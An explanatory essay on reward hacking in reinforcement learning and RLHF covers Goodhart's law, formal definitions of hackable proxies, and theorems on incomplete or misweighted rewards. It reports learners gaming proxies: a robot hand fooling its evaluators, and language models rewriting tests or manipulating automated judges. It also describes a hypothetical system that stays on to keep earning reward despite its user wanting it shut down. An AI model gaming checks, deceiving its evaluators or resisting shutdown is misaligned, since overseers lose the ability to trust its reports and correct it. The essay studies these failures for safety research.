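# How Proxy Rewards Diverge from What Users Want, and When the Divergence Can Be Detected

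## How a learner is trained on feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the learner, improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a score, and changes its behaviour to score higher. For most of what people want from an AI system, such as a helpful answer or a well-written program, nobody knows how to write a formula for that score. Designers therefore train on something they can measure, very often people's judgements of what the system did. Training raises the measured score, but whether it also gives people what they wanted depends on how closely the score matches what they wanted.

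In a standard example of a proxy reward diverging from what people want, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using the judgements of people who watched it on a screen. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand ended up between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be grasping it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) explains that the evaluators could not tell the difference because they saw a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene. They therefore approved of behaviour that nobody wanted. OpenAI then added thick white lines to the scene to give the evaluators a way to judge depth.

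### Policy, reward and return

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, introduces the vocabulary of the field with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses: "on below 70°F, otherwise off" is one possible policy. The *reward* is the score for a single step, here 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 if it is not. The *return* is the summed reward of a whole course of action, so ten steps with the room in range for seven of them have a return of 7. (Many designers count later rewards for less than earlier ones. With chatbots they usually treat a complete answer as one action, and the return is then simply the score of that answer.)

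*Optimisation* means repeatedly adjusting the policy to raise its average return. The thermostat starts by switching the heater at random. Over many runs, the adjustments make switching patterns that earned more reward more likely, and the policy settles into a sensible one.

In this example the reward closely matches what the designer wants. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a block-stacking task in which the two differed. The designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks. Krakovna and colleagues stress that the learning algorithm worked properly and the reward was at fault. A better reward would also have required the red block's top face to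 be above its bottom face and the block to be lined up with the blue one, and it is easy to forget one of these conditions.

The *true reward* is the score that would rank outcomes as the user wants them ranked. Nobody can write it down in full. The *proxy reward* is the score that training raises, here the height of a face. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a learner scores high on the proxy reward but low on the true reward, though their exact definitions differ.

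### User, evaluator and designer

Human feedback often comes from someone other than the *user*, the person the system serves. The *evaluator* is the person or program that gives the feedback, and the *designers* are the people who choose the reward and run the training.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how users, evaluators and designers contributed to training InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The users were customers who typed requests into OpenAI's interface. The evaluators were about 40 contractors who ranked the model's answers to requests written mostly by other people. The designers were OpenAI's researchers, who hired the contractors based on a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the training fits the model to the stated preferences of these contractors and researchers, not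 to any broader notion of human values. Casper and colleagues add that OpenAI selected contractors partly for agreement with the researchers' own judgements, and that roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old.

It is hard to tell from the study how much this matters for users. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had supplied no training data liked the new model at about the same rate as those who had, which rules out a model fitted to the quirks of a few individuals. The result is weaker evidence about customers, who are a much more varied group than the contractors.

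The user and the evaluator are sometimes the same person, as when someone presses a thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer. The evaluator can also be software, such as a test suite that checks a program.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took its modern form in 2017 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. A learner may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and it is impractical to have a person score all of it. They instead collected a modest number of human judgements, fitted a model to predict those judgements, and used the model to score the learner.

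An evaluator sees two or more examples of the learner's behaviour and picks the best one. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, the examples were pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and contractors took three to five seconds over each pair. Contractors could also call the clips equally good or decline to compare them, and the researchers dropped the pairs they declined. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. With language models, the examples are answers to the same request.

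**Fitting the reward model.** The next step needs an assumption about how judgements arise. The usual one is that evaluators tend to choose the option with the higher return but sometimes choose the other, and that they do so more often when the options are close. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write the probability that an evaluator prefers option a to option b as

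P(a preferred to b) = σ(β(G(a) − G(b)))

where G is the return of each option and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The positive number β sets how reliably choices follow returns: near zero, the evaluator is tossing a coin, and at high values the better option nearly always wins. If a has a return of 2, b has a return of 1 and β is 1, the formula gives σ(1), or about 0.73. The evaluator picks the better option roughly three times in four. With β at 3, the figure would be about 0.95.

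The formula uses only the difference between the returns, so returns of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a return, but this does not matter for ranking options, because adding the same amount to every option leaves their order unchanged. If the formula holds and the evaluator sees everything that happened, unlimited comparisons are enough to determine which policy is best. However, Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not choose according to the formula and call the assumption optimistic, and evaluators often see only part of what a system did (partial observability). Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error in their version by assuming that one judgement in ten is random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious.

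The *reward model* is a neural network that takes an example of behaviour and outputs a single number, its estimate of the return. For chatbots it is usually a language model with a small extra layer that produces the number. Training adjusts the network to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. Each comparison contributes a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the network's score and β is absorbed into its scale. The penalty is about 0.31 if the network scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point below. After training on tens of thousands of comparisons (InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 requests, each with several ranked answers), the network's scores match the evaluators' choices fairly well.

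Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a comparison is often only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. The network learns which features winning answers tend to have. It stands in for the evaluators, who may themselves be standing in for the users.

The learner now produces new behaviour, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 customer requests and no human labels. Designers usually start from a model that already answers questions reasonably well, called the *base policy*, and subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the learner's answers become less like the base policy's. They do this because the reward model is only an approximation, and they trust it less the further the learner moves from familiar behaviour.

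The steps can then repeat, with evaluators comparing examples from the improved learner. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start of training in the video game Pong, the learner sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The comparisons covered only the learner's early behaviour, so they were a poor guide to what it did later.

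The method can still work well. OpenAI reported that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, about 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Both InstructGPT results rely on judgements from the same kind of people whose preferences the models had been trained to satisfy.

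### Other feedback in use today

RLHF is now one of several ways companies train language models after their initial training on text, and comparisons are one of several kinds of feedback. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a general pattern in which user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passed tests for working code.

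Ratings on a scale, say from 1 to 5, are used as a proxy for the overall quality of an answer. Designers often convert them to comparisons by pairing the top-rated answer to a request with one of the others. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products are a coarser kind of rating. They are used as a proxy for whether the answer served the user, but they record whether the user was pleased with it at that moment.

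Most users press neither button, but their next message may still show whether they were satisfied. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Team of how to reward AI systems that write software, used a language model to look for such signs in more than 125,000 working sessions between engineers and a coding assistant. The model counted engineers as content if they moved straight on to a new request, and as dissatisfied if they rephrased the same one. Excluding opening requests, it labelled 3.5% of the engineers' messages positive, 20% negative and the rest neutral. The proxy for the engineers' satisfaction is therefore another model's reading of their tone, based mostly on their complaints.

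A written rubric is a list of criteria for judging responses to a particular request. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Some criteria are hard rules, such as requiring exactly five artefacts from different cultures, and others are matters of degree, such as how engaging the language is. A language model usually marks the response against the rubric. The rubric stands in for a knowledgeable reader's judgement, and a response earns credit only for what the rubric's author thought to include.

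Automated tests are the most mechanical kind of feedback. A program checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right, or runs a piece of code to see whether it behaves as expected. For code, passing the tests is a proxy for doing what the user asked. The Qwen Team built its tests from real repairs to public software, and accepted a set of tests only if the faulty code failed it and the repaired code passed. This sensible precaution does not guarantee that the tests match the written request. When the team inspected the tests, it found some for features unrelated to the task, and others that passed only if the output reproduced the original programmer's spelling mistakes.

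In the Qwen Team's assessment, tests are cheap and fairly hard to game but cover only a small part of what the user wants. Language model judges are also cheap and cover more, but a capable learner can exploit their weaknesses. Careful review by human experts is hard to game and covers much of what the user wants, but it costs far too much to use at the scale that training requires.

Whichever feedback the designers choose, they optimise the learner for a proxy rather than the true reward. This raises three questions. How does the gap between the two grow as training continues? Who can notice the gap, given that the evaluators of the robot hand could not? What can the designers do once someone has noticed it, when the learner has already learned from the flawed reward?

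## What counts as divergence from the true objective

Almost every proxy reward differs from the true reward somewhere, and many of these differences do no harm. To judge whether a divergence matters, one needs to know how proxies fail and when a difference becomes a failure.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary management, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it "for control purposes". The better-known version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. In their set-up, a regulator wants more of some goal but can observe only a metric, so the regulator selects whatever scores well on that metric.

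In *regressional* Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high metric also selects for a large error. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Height is only loosely correlated with ability, so the tallest candidates will usually be worse players than their height suggests. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate who scores four points above average on the metric is, on average, two points above average in ability. This effect occurs with every imperfect metric. It is the mildest of the four types, since the selected candidate is still expected to be better than average and the regulator can correct for the expected shortfall.

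*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the objective no longer holds. Wind gauges may read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit, so the usual link between measured wind speed and damage fails in the worst storms. Demski and Garrabrant consider this harder to anticipate, because the change is sharp and observations in the ordinary range give no warning of it.

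In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator changes the metric by some means other than advancing the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, without teaching the students anything. The robot hand that moved between the camera and the ball is another example, because it changed the picture the evaluators judged without improving the grasp. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a version for chatbots. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

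*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when someone with different goals exploits the proxy. In a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Gao and colleagues thought that the language models of 2022 were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy in this way. That judgement is now out of date. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists rewriting tests and manipulating automated judges among the ways models raise their scores.

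The amount of harm also depends on how common extreme errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka on the effects of very strong selection. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, selecting harder on the metric keeps helping. As extreme errors become relatively more common, harder selection stops helping and can eventually make the expected outcome worse. The effects of Goodhart's law therefore range from mild disappointment to disaster, and a designer cannot predict from the four variants which to expect from a particular proxy.

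### When two rewards rank policies differently

A difference between the proxy reward and the true reward matters for training when it changes how the available policies are ranked. Wang and colleagues define the "proxy gap" of an answer as its true reward minus its proxy reward, but this gap can be large without changing the ranking. For example, a proxy that scores every answer exactly 100 points too high does no damage, because the best answer still scores highest.

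Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built the first formal definition on this idea. Take an environment and a set of policies that the learner might adopt, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average return of policy π under two rewards, R₁ and R₂. The rewards are *hackable* if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

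Two rewards are *hackable* if some change of policy would raise the score on one and lower it on the other. If no such change exists, they are *unhackable*, and a learner that improves its proxy reward can never reduce its true reward. This definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy may give two policies the same score even when one has a higher true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true values of cleaning these rooms are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives one point per clean room. The proxy is cruder than the true values but unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable. The table gives the range of true values for each proxy score.

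| Rooms cleaned (proxy score) | True value, kitchen worth 2 | True value, kitchen worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 2.5 to 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

If the kitchen is worth 2, the ranges do not overlap, because even the least valuable pair of rooms (2.5) is worth more than the most valuable single room (2). If the kitchen is worth 3, the ranges overlap, because cleaning only the kitchen earns one proxy point but is worth more than cleaning the attic and bedroom, which earns two proxy points and is worth 2.5.

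A hackable proxy does not always lead to a bad result. A robot with time to clean the attic, bedroom and kitchen will clean all three, which is the best outcome under both the proxy and the true reward. But if its battery lasts for only two rooms, it might clean the attic and bedroom, which is worse for its owner than cleaning only the kitchen.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Even the safe version of the proxy is safe only because the robot chooses rooms without randomness. Suppose instead that it cleaned the whole house on a random 40% of days and did nothing on the others. Its average proxy score would be 1.2 and its average true value 1.8. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day has a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 2. The random robot scores higher on the proxy despite having a lower true value, so allowing random behavior makes the rewards hackable.

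Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are always hackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, unless the rewards are *equivalent*, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, or one is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same score.

The proof mixes the best and worst policies. If two rewards are unhackable and not trivial, some policy must be best under both. If A is best under R₁ and B is best under R₂, then either they tie on one of the rewards, which makes one of them best under both, or the rewards rank them in opposite orders, which unhackability rules out. By the same reasoning, some policy is worst under both. A biased coin toss at the start selects the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the average return rises steadily from the lowest possible value to the highest under both rewards.

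The mixtures therefore form a scale on which every other policy can be placed. Suppose a policy does as well as the mixture at λ = α by R₁, and as well as the mixture at λ = β by R₂. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than the policy by one reward and worse by the other, which makes the rewards hackable. If the rewards are unhackable, then, α and β must be equal for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way. For the cleaning robot, "always clean only the kitchen" is at 2/4.5, or about 0.44, on the true scale and at 1/3 on the proxy scale. The 40% gamble falls between them.

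This argument requires a policy that can remember how the coin landed. Many learners use policies without memory, which choose afresh at every step. For example, a robot that tosses a coin once at the start of a hallway goes all the way to the left or right, while a robot that tosses again at every step wanders. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion for policies without memory by a different argument. Their result holds even among only policies that are close to the best, or only policies that rarely act at random. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) confirms the result by showing that either some small adjustment of the policy raises one return while lowering the other, or the two rewards agree about every policy.

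The conclusion changes when the learner has only a finite list of policies to choose from, such as the eight combinations of rooms, because there may be no policy in the gap between two others. Skalse and colleagues show that for any reward and any finite list, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent. Gradually changing the true reward into its opposite produces one. Two policies must tie before they swap places in the ranking, and the reward at the first tie is an unhackable proxy.

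*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, which fails if there are only two policies. A reward can then only rank policy A first, rank policy B first or score them equally, so any second reward is equivalent, opposed or trivial. In general, the policies must not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each situation. This correction is minor, but the theorem is limited in practice because it guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, and designers may have chosen a different one. With the kitchen worth 3, the robot's proxy is hackable even though the robot has only eight policies.

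### The objection that hackability is too strict

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". In their example, a robot learns to wash dishes, but one of its possible policies solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. That policy scores badly on the dishwashing reward and very well on the true reward, so the two rewards are hackable under the definition. But the robot would never find this policy while learning to wash dishes, so the policy's existence is no reason to distrust the dishwashing reward.

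The definition also gives a trivial disagreement the same weight as a catastrophic one. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only pairs of policies whose true rewards differ by more than a chosen amount, which would remove the trivial cases, but someone would still have to decide what amount matters. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that one cannot tell from hackability whether training produces a beneficial or harmful policy. They are right, because the definition compares two rewards over a set of policies and does not mention which policy the learner ends up with. The theorem also implies that nearly every realistic proxy is hackable, so the label does little to separate good proxies from bad ones.

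### Doing worse than the base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) offer a less demanding definition in *Correlated Proxies*. They argue that a definition of reward hacking must specify what makes a reward a reasonable proxy and how badly a policy must do to count as a failure. They define both relative to a base policy. In a talk on the paper, Laidlaw explains that the base policy may be the behaviour a designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behaviour that supplied the data for a learned reward.

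A reward qualifies as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. To calculate the correlation, r, take each score's distance from its average and divide by its standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary). Then multiply the two results for each action and average the products. The definition requires r to be greater than zero. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy:

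J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

Their main example is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars share a motorway and its on-ramp with human drivers. The true reward is higher when journeys are shorter. The proxy is the average speed of all the cars, and the base policy is a standard model of human driving. Under the base policy, higher speeds correlate with shorter journeys, so average speed qualifies as a proxy. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the autonomous cars to maximise it, a car stopped on the on-ramp and stayed there. Traffic on the motorway moved freely and the average speed rose, but the cars stuck behind the blockage never arrived. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380. Training directly on the true reward, which is possible only in a simulation, gave about −930.

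The correlation was real, but it held for ordinary driving, and human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) shows mathematically that a correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be where the base policy never goes. But Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on the loss for policies that stay close to the base policy.

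Learned rewards can also qualify as proxies. If a reward model's average squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 20% of the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8. A reward model that meets this condition may still be inaccurate on the unfamiliar answers that training produces.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in a small grid world, and in a chatbot experiment where a larger reward model served as the true reward. Each proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it led to a worse result than the base policy. Other researchers had already studied several of these settings as examples of reward hacking, so the experiments are good evidence that the definition covers familiar cases, but weaker evidence about how it would classify disputed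 ones.

### Where the definitions disagree

A designer who gets a sign wrong might produce **a proxy that is the exact opposite of the true reward**. Every policy that improves the proxy then makes the true reward worse, so the two rewards are hackable in the most extreme way. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does not count this as reward hacking, because the correlation is −1 and the reward therefore never qualified as a proxy. They regard this exclusion as an advantage, since the failure lies in choosing an absurd target. The user suffers whether or not it is called reward hacking, but the distinction is useful for detection, because comparing the two scores on ordinary behaviour exposes a sign error, whereas average speed passes that check.

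**A policy that ends up mediocre but better than the base policy.** Suppose the autonomous cars had reached a true reward of −1,000 partway through training, then slipped to −1,800 as their average speed kept rising. That is still better than the base policy's −2,280, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it reward hacking. But it is *over-optimisation*, which means training past the point where further gains in proxy reward lower the true reward. Skalse and colleagues' definition does cover this case, because the proxy reward ranks the later version of the policy above the earlier one, while the true reward ranks it below.

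Laidlaw and colleagues have a reasonable case for leaving out policies that beat the base policy but do worse than one from earlier in training, since nobody expects a proxy to produce the best possible result. But a designer who compared the final policy only with the base policy would see no problem and miss the better, earlier policy.

If the traffic designers had started from a poor base policy, with cars driving so badly that their true reward was −60,000, the blocked on-ramp would count as an improvement, provided that average speed still correlated with journey time under such driving. Marklund and colleagues raise the opposite problem. The definition leaves the choice of base policy open, and a policy that falls below a very good one can still be useful. They add that a single threshold doesn't measure how bad a policy is, so a policy that falls just short of the base policy and one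 that causes a disaster both count as reward hacking.

They propose a threshold that the designer cannot choose, namely the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the system. To measure how far a policy falls below this threshold, they add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In their example, a small grid world, the first value is about 7.8 and the second is 0. A system that lowered the value to 3.9 would undo half of the benefit that people could expect without the system.

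In the traffic simulation, this threshold would be close to the one Laidlaw and colleagues used, because without autonomous cars all the drivers would be human. With chatbots the two thresholds differ. A chatbot that is worse than its base policy may still be better than no chatbot, and Marklund and colleagues' threshold would not show that training had made it worse. Their threshold suits deciding whether to deploy a system at all, while the base policy is the better comparison for judging whether training on the proxy has helped.

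### What each definition requires one to know

A designer could certify that a proxy is unhackable only by knowing how the true reward orders every pair of policies the learner might adopt, and a designer who knew that would have little need for a proxy. Showing that a proxy is hackable takes only one pair that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. But the theorem implies that such pairs exist for almost any proxy, so we learn little about a particular system by finding one among all possible policies.

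Laidlaw and colleagues' definition makes detection possible in principle, because it requires a comparison of only two policies. The designer needs samples of behaviour from the base policy and the trained policy, and an *independent measure*, meaning a measure of quality that played no part in the training. In the traffic case, timing every journey would be enough, as long as the count included the cars waiting on the ramp. Nobody has to write down the true reward in full. (Both definitions do assume that there is a single true reward, which is doubtful when a user's own preferences conflict.)

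The independent measure is hard to get right because it must remain accurate for behaviour that the base policy never produced. Asking more people to watch the robot hand on the same screen, for example, would probably have confirmed the mistake, because they would have preferred the trained hand to the base policy.

To detect reward hacking, designers have to compare the proxy and true rewards on the trained system's behaviour, so they can detect it only after the learner has begun to change. Measuring the correlation carefully before training does not avoid the problem. That would require true scores for a sample of the base policy's behaviour, and Liu and colleagues assume that in practice the true reward is hidden and the exact correlation uncertain. Even a perfect estimate from ordinary driving would not reveal the blocked ramp.

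Designers can also apply Skalse and colleagues' test to successive versions of one learner. If a later version scores higher on the proxy but lower on a sound independent measure, training has produced two versions that the proxy and the measure rank in opposite order. This comparison would catch the cars whose score fell from −1,000 to −1,800, which a check against the base policy would miss.

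## Harm from what the proxy leaves out

A proxy reward can perfectly track some of the things a user cares about and still lead to harm, because the learner can increase those things at the expense of others the proxy omits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modeled this problem mathematically and worked out when the harm becomes unavoidable.

### An incomplete proxy

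In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute the user cares about. The true reward, which they call utility, rises whenever one attribute rises and the rest stay the same. Resources are finite, so the attributes cannot all be high at once, and each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes. The learner starts from the present state and changes the world little by little, within the available resources, until the proxy approaches its highest possible value. They assume nothing about the route the learner takes.

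Their example is a recommender system that chooses what people see online. Four attributes matter: advertising revenue (A), the quality of people's engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. To represent users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen, the model caps the sum of the squares of the four values at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers settle for A + B as the proxy.

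Suppose the system begins with a simple chronological feed, which is diverse and good for the community but earns little. The table shows one way the system could change from there.

| A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, trading diversity for revenue is worthwhile. Lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13 units of the budget (49 − 36), enough to raise revenue from 1 to about 3.7. Near the end, lowering diversity from 1 to 0 frees only one unit, which raises revenue from 7 to just 7.07. The learner makes this trade too, because diversity has no effect on its score. In the last row, the proxy rises by 0.14 while utility falls by almost 2.

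This over-optimisation happens because the learner can score higher by slightly lowering any omitted attribute that is above its minimum and using the freed resources to raise a measured one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove that if the learner converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

### When the loss has no limit

Their main theorem is that, under two conditions, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to or below any given level, however low. This holds whatever route the learner takes.

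One condition is that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must either require more resources than are available or bring utility below the chosen level. (Mathematically, the states that are achievable with the available resources and have at least a given utility form a compact set.) This tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute adds less utility or uses more resources. The other condition is that the minimum possible value of at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

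The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those that are within the resource limit and at least as good as the chosen level. From there, the learner can lower an omitted attribute, if one is above its floor, and use the freed resources to raise the proxy further. Every state within the limit that has a higher proxy score than the starting state is worse than the chosen level, so a learner that keeps raising the proxy must end up in one of these worse states.

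The recommender's loss, by contrast, is limited. With floors at zero, its utility cannot fall below 14.1 when the proxy is at its maximum. Lower floors would not change this, because the square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use budget instead of freeing it.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosopher's study of the model, gives an example in which the loss grows without limit as the floor is lowered. Utility is x + y, say happiness plus beauty, the proxy is x alone, and the budget requires 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. With a floor of 0, the learner ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of 4.25. With a floor of −10, it ends at x = 4.32 and y = −10, for a utility of about −5.7, so it gives up ten units of beauty for 0.07 of happiness. With a floor of −100, it would give up a hundred units of beauty for hardly any more happiness than that.

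Neth objects that the theorem shows only that optimising a proxy would make things worse if the floors were low enough. In his example with a floor of 0, a learner that starts at (2, 2) raises utility from 4 to 4.25, because the floor stops the decline in time. He also points out that the theorem excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. A theorem about unlimited loss has to exclude these functions, but this leaves out many cases in which the loss is limited and still serious.

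Neth offers two other conditions. The first, Minimal Balance, holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum in the best feasible state. The learner then cannot reach that state by maximising the proxy. The recommender satisfies this condition because its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). The second condition, Actual Balance, is stronger and guarantees a loss compared with the present. It holds when some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and reducing it to that minimum would leave the world worse than it is today, whatever happened to the other attributes.

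Actual Balance is sufficient for a loss but not necessary. The recommender fails the condition when it starts from (1, 1, 7, 7), because a feed with no diversity and the other three attributes at 5.77 would have a utility of 17.3, above the initial 16. Optimising A + B still lowers utility to 14.1, because it drives both diversity and well-being to zero.

Both of Neth's conditions concern the long run, and he acknowledges that they do not indicate how soon the loss occurs. He also distinguishes the loss relative to the best achievable state (5.9 here) from the loss relative to the present (1.9 here). Measuring all four attributes would be worthwhile if doing so reduced utility by less than 5.9.

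An obvious remedy is to forbid the learner to change the omitted attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in utility. But in the recommender, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units, which leaves no room for improvement. It would also be hard to enforce, since the designers may not know what they have omitted. (Updating the proxy over time avoids some of these difficulties.)

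### A complete proxy with the wrong weights

A proxy that includes every attribute the user cares about can still fail. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with each of these attributes but trade them off at different rates than the user would. Such a proxy leads the learner to an efficient state, meaning one where no attribute can rise unless another falls. But Cross and colleagues prove that for every efficient state, even the one the user likes least, some such proxy leads the learner there. In their example, the proxy for a restaurant's AI system includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but its weights lead the system to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

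The harm depends on how wrong the proxy's weights are. If the recommender's proxy counted revenue and engagement twice as heavily as diversity and well-being, the learner would end at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), with a utility of 19, close to the maximum of 20. If the proxy counted them ten times as heavily, utility would end at 15.5, which is below where it began and little better than if the proxy left out diversity and well-being entirely.

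Cross and colleagues also consider a proxy that is exactly right in nearly every state. In their example, a controller sets two railway switches, and one of the four possible settings causes a crash. If a proxy scores the other three settings correctly but wrongly gives the crash the highest score, it is right for 75% of settings, yet a perfect optimiser chooses the crash. With more switches, the proxy could be right for a far larger share of settings and still lead to a crash, so high average accuracy does not guarantee a good outcome. However, they stress that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them, and they describe one of their own constructions as not particularly natural.

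### Means treated as ends

Some proxies fail because they reward means as well as ends. People want ends for their own sake, and means only because they lead to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for a means can keep a learner from ever reaching the end.

The example has three states. In the common state, the true reward is 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes the learner to the means, where the true reward is −1 and the learner can either stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the end, which gives a large reward M, and the next step returns it to the common state. The user wants the highest average reward per step.

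Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except at the means, where it gives 5 instead of −1. Completing rounds earns about 1.03 per step on the proxy, but staying at the means earns 5. The best policy under the proxy is to go to the means and stay there, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. Any proxy reward for the means above about 0.99, only 1% of the reward for the end, has the same effect.

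Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the three-state example. The *value* of a state is the reward a learner can expect from there onwards, compared with its long-run average. With the numbers above, the end has a value 99 points higher than the common state, and the means has a value 97 points higher because it leads directly to the end. Suppose the proxy is a weighted mixture of true reward and value. For any fixed weight on value, however small, the best policy under the proxy stays at the means once the end is rewarding enough and hard enough to reach. With the numbers above, a weight of just over 2% is enough.

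The result depends on the learner being unable to return often to the most rewarding states, and being able to remain easily in a state that leads to them but is worth little in itself. Marklund and colleagues find both conditions in an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained a learner on the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward learned from people. The player must use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, so the learner stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

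Marklund and colleagues' other cases are hypothetical. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might earn reward when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, an early step in treatment. Curing the patient would end the reward, so the therapist might repeat that step indefinitely. Similarly, a system that earns reward for steps towards shutting down might stay on to keep earning it, even though its user wants it to shut down. A provider could correct each case after noticing it, but they expect that another way of earning reward might then replace it.

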